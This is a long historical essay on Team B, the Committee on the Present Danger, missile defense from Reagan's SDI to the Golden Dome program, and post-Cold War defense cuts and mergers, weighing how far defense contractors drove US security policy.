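Team B's defenders can point to a long run of low estimates. In 1964 the intelligence agencies wrote that they saw no reason to think the Soviet Union wanted as many intercontinental missiles as the United States. By 1968 they expected it to take the lead soon. Senator Malcolm Wallop, a Republican, complained in separate comments in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report that the agencies had then doubted the Soviet Union would go much further, and were wrong again. It was fair to ask why analysts who had once badly overestimated Soviet missiles had gone on to underestimate them.

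Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democrat, answered the complaint that the panelists all thought alike. He argued that the panel's purpose was to challenge the official view, so it made sense to choose people who disagreed with it, just as a similar exercise in 1962 would have needed skeptics of the missile gap. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits the panel with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat, and says some of the habits the panel criticized persist.

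The committee as a whole agreed that outside review was legitimate and that the panel had made some valid criticisms. But it found that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome on Soviet objectives. It also blamed the agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to debate famous opponents. Senator Gary Hart, a Democrat, went further and called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate more pessimistic. He noted that military and civilian agencies could already record dissents, and that the Defense Department had more people on the official team than the CIA did.

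Wallop thought the committee had avoided the real issue by refusing to decide who was right, since estimates should be judged by their accuracy. He had a point, but Team B fares badly by that standard. It explained the low estimates of the 1960s well, but its forecasts for the 1980s were poor.

The panel's influence on the official estimate is also easy to exaggerate. The estimates had already become more pessimistic in 1974 and 1975, as the panel itself acknowledged, so some of the change in 1976 would probably have come without it. The final 1976 version held that the Soviets were seeking the ability to fight and survive a nuclear war. The State Department's intelligence chief dissented because he thought it overstated the threat, and even the CIA dissented from parts of it, including the section on the Backfire. Prados believes that Team B emboldened the hawks inside the agencies, but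 Bush denied that the panel had put pressure on the estimate, and the Senate committee rejected a press report that it had turned the estimate around "180 degrees".

Rival estimates remain a good idea, and Congress tried a version in 1998 with the Rumsfeld Commission on missile threats. They are most useful when the rivals are likely to make different mistakes. In 1960 the Army and the Navy disagreed with the Air Force and came closer to the truth. In 1976 the CIA faced pressure only to raise its estimate of the Soviet threat. A second panel with the opposite instructions would have required few resources, and might have asked how a country that was struggling to feed itself could have accurate missiles and undetected anti-submarine systems.

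### The Committee on the Present Danger

Few people would have heard of Team B if its conclusions had stayed secret. The Boston Globe published a leak in October 1976, and The New York Times put the story on its front page on December 26. Pipes had wanted to declassify the report. When the CIA refused, he soon published articles on the same themes without the secret material.

In March 1976 Nitze and Eugene Rostow, a former under secretary of state, met for lunch in Washington with Richard Allen, Max Kampelman and Elmo Zumwalt, all opponents of détente. They agreed to form a committee to alert the public to the Soviet threat, which became the Committee on the Present Danger. Team B first met five months later, so the committee did not grow out of it, though the same circle of people produced both.

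The Committee announced its formation on November 11, 1976, nine days after Carter's election, and warned of a "Soviet drive for dominance". Nelson's (1976) Associated Press report on the launch listed former cabinet members of both parties, including Dean Rusk, secretary of state under Kennedy and Johnson. The Committee called for higher military spending without naming a figure. David Packard, deputy defense secretary under Nixon, suggested growth of 2 to 4 percent after inflation, and Nitze wanted more.

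Membership in the Committee was by invitation. *To Be Free, Secure, and Influential*, a historian's abstract, argues that the founders made it nonprofit and nonpartisan so that the press would treat them as concerned experts. Many of them were experts, but Nitze belonged to both the Committee and Team B. A newspaper reader who saw his warnings in the Committee's statements and Team B's in a leak could easily have taken them for two independent opinions.

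The Committee first tried and failed to stop the Senate from confirming Paul Warnke as Carter's arms control director. It then ran a much larger campaign against SALT II, in which its staff and members published pamphlets, commissioned opinion polls and tracked how each senator planned to vote. According to Vaisse's (2002) guide to the archive, in *Register of the Committee on the Present Danger records*, drafts in the files show that this private lobby was also "intimately involved" in preparing the Senate Armed Services Committee's report on the treaty, which senators would read as their own colleagues' findings.

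### Conviction or contractor money

Contractors stood to gain from the spending the Committee wanted, so the sources of its funding matter. The Committee began with about $75,000 from 40 contributors, and Nelson reported that much of this came from its own executive committee. A critical profile, Militarist Monitor's *Committee on the Present Danger*, traces the start-up grant to Packard, a founder of the electronics company Hewlett-Packard. In 1984 the Committee's budget was $300,000 from 1,100 contributors, with a limit of $10,000 a year from any one source.

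The Committee is also supposed to have had a rule against taking money from defense contractors, but this is unconfirmed. Its archive contains a folder labeled "Contributions declined or returned", which is consistent with such a rule but could just as well hold checks that the Committee turned down for other reasons. Militarist Monitor counts $300,000 in grants by 1981 from three funds connected with Richard Scaife, an heir to an oil and banking fortune. Under the limit of $10,000 a year, three funds could have given only $180,000 from 1976 to 1981, so the limit either came later or had exceptions.

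These sums suggest that conviction drove the committee more than industry did. Scaife's money did not come from weapons, and a campaign that began on $75,000 did not need a contractor's backing. Packard came closest to an industry link because his company had military customers, but his fortune did not depend on defeating SALT II. The members did have other things to gain, since retired officers were defending the programs of their old services and many members hoped to return to government.

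Forty-six members of the Committee on the Present Danger advised Reagan's transition team, according to Militarist Monitor, and one critic counted 32 in his administration. Peter Pry repeats the count of 32 in a study for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (2010), a Pentagon body. In this case, the revolving door brought critics of government policy into the offices that ran it. Rostow became director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Nitze became a chief negotiator with the Soviets, and Pipes joined the White House staff. Reagan himself had accepted membership in the Committee but took no active part.

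### Why SALT II failed

The Senate never voted on SALT II. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and in January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside. Years later, Midge Decter, speaking for a revived Committee, claimed in The New York Sun's *Committee on Present Danger Is Being Revived* that the original group had succeeded because it had a single purpose. As a supporter, she had reason to credit the group, and her explanation omits the invasion.

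Still, the Committee had done most of its work before the invasion. The Senate held its hearings on the treaty in 1979, and 34 senators were enough to block it. If Carter had been sure of the votes that autumn, he could have pressed for ratification before Soviet troops moved. Organized opposition may therefore have delayed the vote until the invasion made ratification hopeless. But nobody can say how many senators the Committee persuaded. Some had their own objections to the treaty, and the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran that November had already made Carter look weak.

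Public opinion had also begun to turn against détente before the Committee existed. Cahn records that Ford defended détente on television in January 1976 but dropped the word from his speeches in March, after Reagan came within a percentage point of beating him in New Hampshire. Soviet and Cuban support for one side in Angola's civil war had given Reagan a good argument. Voters were responding to events and to a popular candidate before Team B or the Committee had published anything. The Committee brought respected names and detailed arguments to the opposition, and these probably influenced senators more than the public.

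The Committee's effect on the weapons that followed is even less certain. Pry argues that Reagan's offensive nuclear programs were largely Carter's, and that the B-1 bomber was the only real difference between the two men's plans in 1980. Pry works for the National Institute for Public Policy, which also defends Team B, and he wants to show that Reagan was no radical. But Carter had supported the MX missile, the Trident II missile and new cruise missiles, so many of these weapons would probably have gone ahead if he had been re-elected. Carter may have backed some of them to answer critics like Nitze, in which case the Committee had influenced the buildup before any of its members took office.

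After his election, Reagan chose to observe SALT II's limits for the period the treaty specified, even though the Senate had never approved it. Vaisse records that this disappointed the Committee's members.

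## Missile defense, from Reagan's 1983 speech to Golden Dome

Reagan kept to SALT II's limits, but in 1983 he began a missile defense program that another treaty constrained. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union had promised not to defend their whole territory against each other's long-range missiles. Each government gave up a means of protecting its own people, which makes the treaty one of the clearest cases of restraint in arms control. The United States left the treaty in 2002. The companies that build missile defenses gained a great deal from the withdrawal, and some had given money to groups that campaigned for it.

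### Why the treaty limited defenses

The treaty's supporters reasoned that a shield would lead the other side to build more missiles. Suppose one country has 200 warheads and believes it needs all of them to deter an attack. Its rival builds 100 interceptors, each able to destroy one warhead. The first country cannot know how well the interceptors work, so it assumes that every one will hit and adds 100 warheads, which takes only ten missiles if each carries ten. If half the interceptors miss, 250 of the 300 warheads will get through, 50 more than before the rival built the shield.

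A weak shield could also make a crisis more dangerous. It could not stop an all-out attack, but it might stop the few missiles an enemy had left after a surprise attack destroyed the rest. A country with such a shield would have more reason to strike first, and its enemy would know that.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) that limiting missile defenses "would be a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". Each could defend its capital and one missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each site, and a 1974 protocol cut the two sites to one. They also promised not to develop, test or deploy defenses based at sea, in the air or in space. Either could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its "supreme interests".

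The United States built its one site in North Dakota. Congress voted to close it within months of its opening in 1975 because Soviet missiles could easily overwhelm it, and the contractors who had built it could not prevent the closure.

### The campaign for a shield

Engineers from industry were among the first to argue for defenses in space. In 1979 Senator Malcolm Wallop, a critic of the CIA's low missile estimates, helped four engineers from Lockheed, TRW, Perkin-Elmer and the Draper Laboratory brief Congress on orbiting lasers. All four organizations could expect work from such a program.

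Daniel Graham, the retired general who had served on Team B, preferred simpler weapons. His group, High Frontier, proposed in 1982 to put 432 satellites in orbit, each carrying small interceptors. Wealthy friends of Reagan, including the brewer Joseph Coors, supported the effort. A High Frontier staff list, in a file at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, names one specialist in defense technology and two people who handled publicity. The Pentagon rejected the plan that year because it depended on capabilities that nobody had yet developed, but Reagan listened to Graham. The same file contains a friendly letter from Reagan thanking Graham for dedicating a book to him.

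In September 1982, Edward Teller, the physicist who had championed the hydrogen bomb, went to the White House and made the case to Reagan for a laser powered by a nuclear explosion. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which Teller had helped to found, was developing the device. Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons program, resigned that post in 1985 in protest at what he considered Teller's overoptimistic reports to senior officials. The laser never became a weapon. Officials who could not check secret research depended on Teller as much as they had on the forecasters of the missile gap, although he had exaggerated a remedy rather than a danger.

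Reagan had his own reasons to listen. In 1979 he visited the air defense command center in Colorado, asked what the country could do about a single incoming missile, and learned that it could do nothing. He found it intolerable that a president could only accept an attack or retaliate. The weapons laboratories had some influence on this view too, since Teller had arranged a briefing on missile defense for him at Livermore in 1967.

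In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, delivered on March 23, Reagan (1983) asked the country's scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He ordered only a research program, warned that it might not succeed before the end of the century, and promised to stay within the ABM Treaty. He partly conceded the treaty's logic, admitting that defenses paired with offensive weapons could be "viewed as fostering an aggressive policy".

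The proposal surprised much of Reagan's own government. His staff had worked on the speech for about 72 hours, "right down to deadline", as Reagan (1983) wrote in his *Diary Entry* for that day. The secretary of state learned of the passage on missile defense only two days before the speech. According to the Air & Space Forces Association's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004), 80 percent of the address concerned other matters, chiefly rearmament. Contractors had encouraged the idea of space weapons in general, but they could hardly have campaigned for a passage that even the secretary of state had not known about until so late.

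### Contracts and a new reading of the treaty

The research program became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars". SDI's funding rose from $1.4 billion in 1985 to $3.6 billion in 1988, according to the Pentagon's budget history, though each year Congress gave Reagan less than he requested. Lockheed, Boeing, TRW and the nuclear weapons laboratories received large shares, and smaller contracts went to companies and universities across the country. Thousands of university scientists signed a pledge to refuse the money, showing an independence that their predecessors in the 1950s had seldom shown.

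In February 1985 Paul Nitze, the founder of the Committee on the Present Danger and by then Reagan's arms control adviser, set a demanding test for the program. He proposed that the United States deploy a shield only if it could survive an attack and was "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding defenses had to cost less than adding the missiles to defeat them. Otherwise the Soviet Union could win the race in the example above while spending less than the United States.

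The treaty was a more immediate obstacle, since it banned even testing weapons in space. In October 1985 the administration announced that the ban did not apply to new technologies. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, had based the argument on the treaty's definition of an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. If the treaty covered only those components, he argued, the United States could develop and test lasers in space. The two governments had agreed separately to discuss limits on systems that used "other physical principles", and Sofaer took this to mean that the treaty itself did not limit such systems until they were ready to deploy.

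Most of the treaty's American negotiators disagreed. They thought the word "currently" showed that the list was only illustrative, and that negotiators who wanted to ban space-based defenses would hardly have exempted the most likely kind. *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, a summary on the history site Atomic Archive, supports their view by describing the ban as a way to reduce "the pressures of technological change". Reagan followed the older reading in practice but insisted that the new one was legally sound. In 1987 Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, published a long rebuttal of the new reading. Congress then refused to fund tests that the older reading prohibited, although every firm with an SDI contract stood to gain from freer testing.

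Independent scientists also weakened the case for early deployment. In April 1987 the American Physical Society published a study of lasers and particle beams by a panel with access to secret research. The panel concluded that all the candidate weapons needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality, and that it would take at least ten years of research to judge whether they would work. One of its two chairmen, Nicolaas Bloembergen, had helped found nonlinear optics, and the military's decades of interest in that field had evidently not stopped him from giving unwelcome advice.

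### Reykjavik

The program had its greatest effect on arms control before it produced any weapon. In October 1986 Reagan met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Reykjavik. They came close to agreeing to halve their long-range nuclear forces, and then discussed giving up all ballistic missiles, or even all nuclear weapons, within ten years. In return, Gorbachev wanted both countries to stay in the ABM Treaty for those ten years and to keep SDI research in the laboratory. Reagan refused to limit testing to the laboratory, and the summit ended without an agreement.

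Reagan was defending a program he believed would make disarmament safe, and he offered to share the technology. Contractors did not take part in the talks, and there is no evidence that he was thinking of their business. Any influence they had was less direct. Engineers and laboratory directors had spent seven years telling politicians that such weapons were within reach, and a president who saw SDI as a distant hope might have been more willing to give up ten years of testing.

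The failure did less damage than it first appeared to. Gorbachev later dropped his demand, and the two countries banned their intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and agreed to large cuts in long-range weapons in 1991. Even if Reagan had given way, the armed forces and European allies would probably have fiercely resisted the complete abolition of ballistic missiles. The dispute over testing certainly delayed the cuts in long-range forces by several years. Some of Reagan's supporters argue that fear of SDI led Gorbachev to negotiate, but he also faced a failing economy, and he signed both treaties while the program continued.

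### The Rumsfeld Commission and the end of the treaty

SDI lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1993 President Bill Clinton's defense secretary, Les Aspin, announced "the end of the Star Wars era", canceled the plan for interceptors in orbit and shifted most of the remaining work to defense against shorter-range missiles. Republicans revived the idea of a national missile defense in their 1994 election manifesto, the Contract with America, and won both houses of Congress that year.

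Supporters of missile defense needed a new threat to justify it. In 1995 the intelligence agencies forecast that, for the next fifteen years, no country beyond the established nuclear powers would have a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states. Republicans distrusted the forecast, and Congress set up a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary. In July 1998 the commission reported that North Korea or Iran could have such a missile within about five years of deciding to build one, possibly with little warning. Six weeks later North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan.

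The commission was a better exercise than Team B. Paul Wolfowitz served on both, but the commission's nine members also included Richard Garwin, a physicist and leading critic of missile defense, and their findings were unanimous. The commission was right to warn that the agencies knew little about how quickly these programs could advance. But the 1995 forecast held up, since no new country had tested a missile of that range by 2010. North Korea first did so in 2017, nineteen years after the commission's report. Many politicians had treated the commission's description of what a determined country could do as a prediction.

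Advocacy groups spread the commission's message, most actively the Center for Security Policy, which took donations from Boeing, Lockheed Martin, other contractors and conservative foundations. In March 1999 the Senate voted 97 to 3 for a bill that made it national policy to deploy a limited missile defense as soon as the technology allowed, and Clinton signed it that summer. He then tried to persuade Russia to amend the treaty to permit a site in Alaska. Russia refused, an interceptor failed a test in July 2000, and Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor.

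President George W. Bush, with Rumsfeld as his defense secretary, gave notice on December 13, 2001, that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The withdrawal took effect six months later, and within days workers broke ground on a missile defense site in Alaska.

In May 2002, Bush and President Vladimir Putin agreed to cut their countries' deployed long-range warheads by about two-thirds, which at first seemed to refute the theory behind the ABM Treaty. But Russia's aging arsenal was shrinking anyway, and a few dozen interceptors could not have stopped a Russian attack. In 2018 Putin presented several new weapons, all designed to get past missile defenses, including a maneuvering glider and a nuclear-powered torpedo. He described them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal, though he also had other motives for showing them off.

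### What the money bought

The United States had spent more than $60 billion on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) by the end of the century without producing an operable system, according to an introduction by historians to an online edition of Reagan's *Address to the Nation on Defense and National Security* (1983). The Missile Defense Agency, which took over in 2002, received more than $170 billion in its first two decades.

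That money paid for 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, among much else. From 1999 to 2023, this system hit its target in 12 of 21 tests, under conditions the testers had planned. If each interceptor has a 57 percent chance of success and misses are unrelated, four shots will stop a warhead about 97 percent of the time, so 44 interceptors could handle eleven warheads. The odds are worse if misses have a common cause, such as a design flaw or a decoy that diverts every interceptor. Defenses against shorter-range missiles, which the treaty never limited, have done considerably better in tests and combat.

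Missile defense funding has fallen several times. It dropped from $3.8 billion in 1993 to $2.8 billion in 1994 after Clinton's review. Bush later raised it from $4.8 billion to $7.8 billion in a single year, but in 2009 Robert Gates, by then the defense secretary, cut about $1.4 billion and canceled several projects.

### Whether contractors made the difference

Some evidence supports the industry explanation. Contractors lent engineers to the early campaign, gave money to groups that opposed the treaty, and won the work when the treaty ended. But they had these interests throughout, while policy changed repeatedly. It changed most when a new president or congressional majority took over, and the party in power predicts the budget better than anything the contractors did. Republicans had come to regard missile defense as Reagan's unfinished work, and many of them objected in principle to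 a treaty that left Americans undefended.

The best argument on the merits was the threat from North Korea, which did eventually build missiles that could reach the United States. A small defense against them is reasonable to want. But the threat explains the site in Alaska better than it explains the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, because Clinton had sought an amendment that would have permitted the site and kept the treaty's other limits. Bush might have secured such an amendment if he had kept trying, although Russia's earlier refusal makes that uncertain.

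The treaty would therefore probably have ended in 2002 without any help from contractors, but they may have mattered more when budgets were smaller. The program's annual funding never fell below $2.8 billion after the mid-1980s, even when the Soviet threat had gone and no defense against long-range missiles worked. Clinton's officials had some good reasons to continue, since Iraqi missiles had killed American soldiers in 1991. But an established program with laboratories, engineers and supporters in Congress is also much harder to end than to shrink. Bush could begin building quickly because others had kept the work going.

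### Golden Dome

President Donald Trump has returned to Reagan's larger ambition. His party's 2024 platform promised a shield over the whole country, and he ordered one in January 2025, a week after taking office. The project, now called Golden Dome, would include interceptors in orbit, which the ABM Treaty would have forbidden. Estimates of its cost differ enormously.

| Estimate | What it covers | Cost |
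|---|---|---|
| Trump, May 2025 | The shield as he announced it | $175 billion |
| Golden Dome office, 2026 | The planned system | $185 billion |
| Congressional Budget Office (CBO), 2025 | Space-based parts only, over 20 years | up to $542 billion |
| CBO, May 2026 | A system that meets Trump's order, over 20 years | $1.2 trillion |
| CBO, May 2026 | The same system without space interceptors | $448 billion |

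CBO, Congress's nonpartisan budget analyst, attributes about 60 percent of its $1.2 trillion estimate for Golden Dome to the space interceptors. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* quotes CBO's reasoning at length. An interceptor must reach a missile during the three to five minutes that the missile's engines burn, so it has to be nearby and in low orbit. Satellites in low orbit cannot stay over one country, so most of them will be elsewhere at any moment. CBO therefore assumes that 7,800 interceptors are necessary to keep about 20 within reach, enough for two shots at each of ten missiles. Each interceptor would last about five years, so the country would need some 30,000 over two decades.

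These figures allow a rough version of Nitze's test. If the number of interceptors grows in proportion to the number of missiles, each additional enemy missile requires 780 more interceptors. At $22 million each, they would cost about $17 billion, not counting replacements, and no long-range missile costs nearly that much. The American Physical Society's newer study found that stopping a single modern solid-fuel missile could take at least 1,600 interceptors, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome*. CBO also warns that rivals might respond by building more missiles, as the treaty's drafters expected.

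General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, rejects such estimates. He told Congress that outside groups "just take the cost of a legacy system" and multiply it, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). CBO had to invent a design because the Pentagon has not published its own. CBO received its first briefing from Guetlein's office only five days before a Senate hearing on September 29, according to *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026). Guetlein has also promised not to produce the interceptors that strike missiles during launch if they prove unaffordable (Defense One, 2026). That would be a considerable restraint if he keeps to it.

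Technology companies have joined the older contractors. In April 2026 the Space Force announced contracts worth up to $3.2 billion with twelve companies for prototype interceptors. *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* (Jamison, 2026) lists Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons, alongside Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon. Elon Musk's SpaceX had the widest role. In July, Airforce Technology's *Sensor to shooter* (2026) described the company as building nearly every layer of the shield.

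The Pentagon has since dropped SpaceX, Turion Space and a division of General Dynamics from the group developing software to control the interceptors because their first results fell short, according to a *Bloomberg* report relayed by Kommersant (2026). SpaceX still works on two military satellite networks and on other software for the shield. Officials were evidently willing to remove a powerful company from at least one part of the program for poor work.

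Senator Jeff Merkley, the Democrat who requested CBO's estimate, calls Golden Dome "a massive giveaway to defense contractors" in his office's statement *CBO Tells Merkley*. Contractors do benefit and now have a reason to defend the program, but Trump and his party committed to it before these contracts existed. The president's decision also came first in 1983.

With no treaty in force, Congress's control of the money is the main restraint left. The Pentagon asked for $17.5 billion for Golden Dome for 2027. *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR* (Smith, 2026) reports that $17.1 billion of that depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the majority party pass spending without the minority's votes. Republican leaders may not attempt another such bill. In November the Republican-controlled Senate Appropriations Committee instead offered $9.4 billion through the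 ordinary budget, warning that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the project's success (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*).

The White House has since asked Congress for $5 billion in the stopgap bill it needs to pass by December 11, arguing that production cannot otherwise continue. Some contractors will do well whatever Congress decides about weapons in orbit. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* summary also includes $32 billion for other defensive interceptors, many of which Lockheed Martin and Raytheon make.

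## The fall in defense spending after the Cold War

Missile defense kept most of its funding after the Soviet Union collapsed, but the defense budget as a whole fell by about a third after inflation between 1985 and 1998. Spending on new weapons fell by two-thirds over the same period. If contractors could block spending cuts whenever they stood to lose money, they would have prevented these, so this period is the strongest historical evidence against the fear that contractors control policy.

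### How far spending fell

The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Budget for FY2001*, a summary published in February 2000. They are adjusted for inflation to fiscal 2001 dollars and measure budget authority, the money that Congress allows the Pentagon and related agencies to commit. They exclude the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, most of which allies paid.

| | 1985 | 1998 | Change |
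|---|---|---|---|
| Total defense budget | $448 billion | $291 billion | −35% |
| Procurement | $138 billion | $47 billion | −66% |
| Research and development | $46 billion | $39 billion | −16% |
| Operations and maintenance | $122 billion | $104 billion | −14% |
| Military personnel | $112 billion | $77 billion | −31% |
| Defense spending as a share of GDP | 6.1% | 3.1% | about half |
| Troops on active duty | 2.15 million | 1.41 million | −35% |

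Procurement, the part of the budget that matters most to weapons makers, fell furthest, from 31 percent of the total to 16 percent. One reason is that the armed forces could stop ordering tanks and aircraft and still use the ones they had bought under Reagan.

Thomson (1998), in the Labor Department's *Monthly Labor Review*, counted 2.5 million fewer defense-related jobs in 1996 than in 1987. About a million of the lost jobs were in government, including the armed forces. The other 1.5 million were in private companies, including about 605,000 at firms that supplied defense contractors rather than the Pentagon directly.

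US defense spending began to fall before the Cold War ended. The budget peaked in fiscal 1985 and was 10 percent lower by fiscal 1989, which ended weeks before the Berlin Wall opened. Reagan was president for most of that time, but Congress was trying to reduce the deficit. In February 1986 his administration planned to give the Pentagon $396 billion in 1991, but the Pentagon got less than $300 billion. Contractors could not keep the buildup going even with a sympathetic president and a Soviet rival. The larger cuts, however, came after the Soviet Union had lost its allies in Eastern Europe, so the period offers less evidence about whether a government will restrain spending while a rival is still competing.

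### The Last Supper

In 1993, Defense Secretary Les Aspin invited the heads of the largest defense contractors to dinner at the Pentagon. Norman Augustine, who ran Martin Marietta, recalls in WBUR's *The last supper* (2023) that he sat next to Aspin and asked why they were there. Aspin told him he would find out in about 15 minutes and added, "You probably aren't going to like it."

After the meal, William Perry, Aspin's deputy, showed the guests a graph with more companies on it than the shrinking budget could support. He urged them to merge, but said the Pentagon would not choose the survivors. He told them to expect spending to stay low, at what he later called "a new low plateau," according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Augustine named the dinner the Last Supper. A Pentagon study that year concluded that the country needed two fighter manufacturers instead of five, and one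 bomber manufacturer instead of three.

The companies merged quickly. Northrop bought Grumman, and Lockheed combined with Martin Marietta, which had agreed to buy General Electric's aerospace business in November 1992, before the dinner. By 1998 five companies contained what had been 51 separate firms fourteen years earlier, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Distillation of the Defense Industry* (1998). The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) describes this as a decline "from 51 to 5" prime contractors, the firms that hold contracts directly with the Pentagon, although many other firms still had such contracts. The Pentagon's list of five includes General Dynamics in place of Litton, which is on the magazine's list.

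The number of companies that can build a particular weapon is a better measure of how much choice the Pentagon lost. The same Pentagon report gives these numbers.

| Type of weapon | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

People often blame the dinner for many of the Pentagon's problems, including, in Silicon Valley, its long separation from commercial technology. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025) argues that the industry would have consolidated without it. A Bush administration official had given contractors almost the same message in 1992. The number of companies supplying key defense sectors had already fallen from about 118,000 to 38,000 between 1982 and 1987, when the budget was at or near its peak. Mullins also cites research that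 found defense mergers tracked mergers in the whole economy more closely than they tracked defense spending.

The Pentagon's report, however, links mergers to falling budgets. It cites a study that put defense mergers at $10 billion to $11 billion a year when budgets were falling, but only $4.5 billion a year during the nine years of growth after September 11, 2001. In the 1990s, the defense budget fell during a national merger boom, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Perry probably sped up mergers that were already happening. In either case, contractors could not reverse the cuts, so they merged and looked for foreign customers.

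### Paying for the mergers

In July 1993 the Pentagon agreed to pay part of defense contractors' merger costs, including the costs of laying off workers, closing plants and moving equipment. GAO's *Defense Industry Restructuring* notes that the Pentagon had always shared such costs when a single company reorganized, so the new policy extended an old practice to mergers. Critics called the policy "payoffs for layoffs", and in 1994 Congress required a senior official to certify that each merger was expected to save the government money.

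*Defense Industry* (1998), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, examined seven of these mergers. The Pentagon expected to pay $856 million toward them and had paid $315 million by the end of 1997. It estimated that it had already saved $2.1 billion after these costs. GAO agreed that the mergers had reduced the companies' costs by hundreds of millions of dollars, but nobody could work out how much of those savings had lowered the price of weapons.

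Some of the savings claimed from mergers would have happened without them. Lockheed Martin credited its merger with 1,153 job cuts in one division in 1995, although Lockheed had forecast 849 cuts there before the merger. The government was also slow to receive its share. Contractors took an average of 21 months after announcing a merger to include the savings in the rates they used to price new work. In the meantime, the Pentagon awarded them about $3.9 billion in fixed-price work and rarely included a clause that would let it reduce the price later.

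These payments were small compared with the drop of about $90 billion in the industry's annual weapons sales to the Pentagon. The mergers may have mattered more to later policy. For many weapons the Pentagon is a monopsony, or the only buyer, which gives it great power over competing suppliers. It has much less power over the only company that can build a tank, because it cannot let that company fail. Jacques Gansler, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told Air & Space Forces Magazine in 1998 that for products such as submarines the government might have to accept "the inefficiencies and the subsidies" needed to keep an industry alive.

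Officials did see the danger of consolidation. In 1998 the Justice Department and the Pentagon opposed a merger between Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which would have given one company 28 percent of the Pentagon's combined spending on procurement and research. The companies abandoned the deal.

### Closing bases

Members of Congress defend military bases and weapons factories because their voters work there. After the Pentagon closed many bases in the 1960s and 1970s, Congress passed a law in 1977 that required long studies before any major closure and allowed opponents to challenge those studies in court. The law effectively stopped the Pentagon from closing large bases in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)*.

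Under ordinary rules, members of Congress can save their bases by trading votes. A senator from Maine votes to keep a base in California open, and a senator from California does the same for a base in Maine. Each closure seriously harms one place and saves every other taxpayer very little, so few members have much reason to refuse the trade.

Congress first tried a way around this in 1988, and a 1990 law set the rules for further rounds of base closures in 1991, 1993 and 1995. The defense secretary drew up a list of bases to close or shrink. An independent commission held public hearings, visited bases and could change the list. The president then had to accept the commission's whole list or send it back. Once he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected the entire list within 45 days.

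Suppose the list names 30 bases to close. A member whose district has one of them cannot trade votes with a colleague to save both their bases, because Congress cannot amend the list. He has to persuade a majority to reject all 30 closures, and most members represent districts with no base on the list. Even if he wins, the president, who has already approved the list, can veto the resolution. Members could still vote against the list to please their voters, knowing that it would survive. Congress also had to commit itself to this procedure in 1990, before anyone knew whose bases would be on the list.

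The four rounds recommended closing or shrinking 97 major bases. *Military Base Closures* cites GAO's estimate that the rounds had saved $16.7 billion by the end of fiscal 2001 and would save $6.6 billion a year after that. The procedure overcame an alliance of local interests that had blocked closures for a decade, but only when Congress chose to use it. Defense Secretary William Cohen asked for two more rounds in 1997, but the next one did not take place until 2005. The Pentagon then asked for another every year from 2013 to 2017 without success.

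### Nuclear cuts without a treaty

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons from foreign bases and from ships, and challenged the Soviet Union to do the same. A failed coup in Moscow the month before had raised fears about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. Mikhail Gorbachev responded with his own cuts eight days later. Bush announced further cuts in January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, responded the next day.

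These announcements became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* estimates that they led the two sides to withdraw perhaps 17,000 weapons. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) reports that the American stockpile halved between 1990 and 1994, the country's largest reduction in so short a time.

Bush could move this quickly because he needed no agreement on the details and no vote in the Senate, where SALT II had stalled. But the promises included no inspections, so neither government could be sure that the other had kept them. They also had no legal force, so a later president could abandon them without anyone's approval.

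The initiatives are weaker evidence about the power of contractors, because the government had already paid for most of the weapons it withdrew and few companies had much to lose. Bush's second announcement cost the industry more, because he also decided to stop building the B-2 stealth bomber after 20 aircraft.

### Programs that survived

The Air Force had once planned to buy 132 B-2s. Congress later provided money that supporters hoped would restart production, but the money paid only for converting a test aircraft into the twenty-first bomber. The Navy had wanted 29 Seawolf submarines, which were designed to hunt Soviet submarines, but Bush tried to stop at one. Congress insisted on a second, and Clinton supported a third, largely to keep a Connecticut shipyard working until the next class of submarine was ready.

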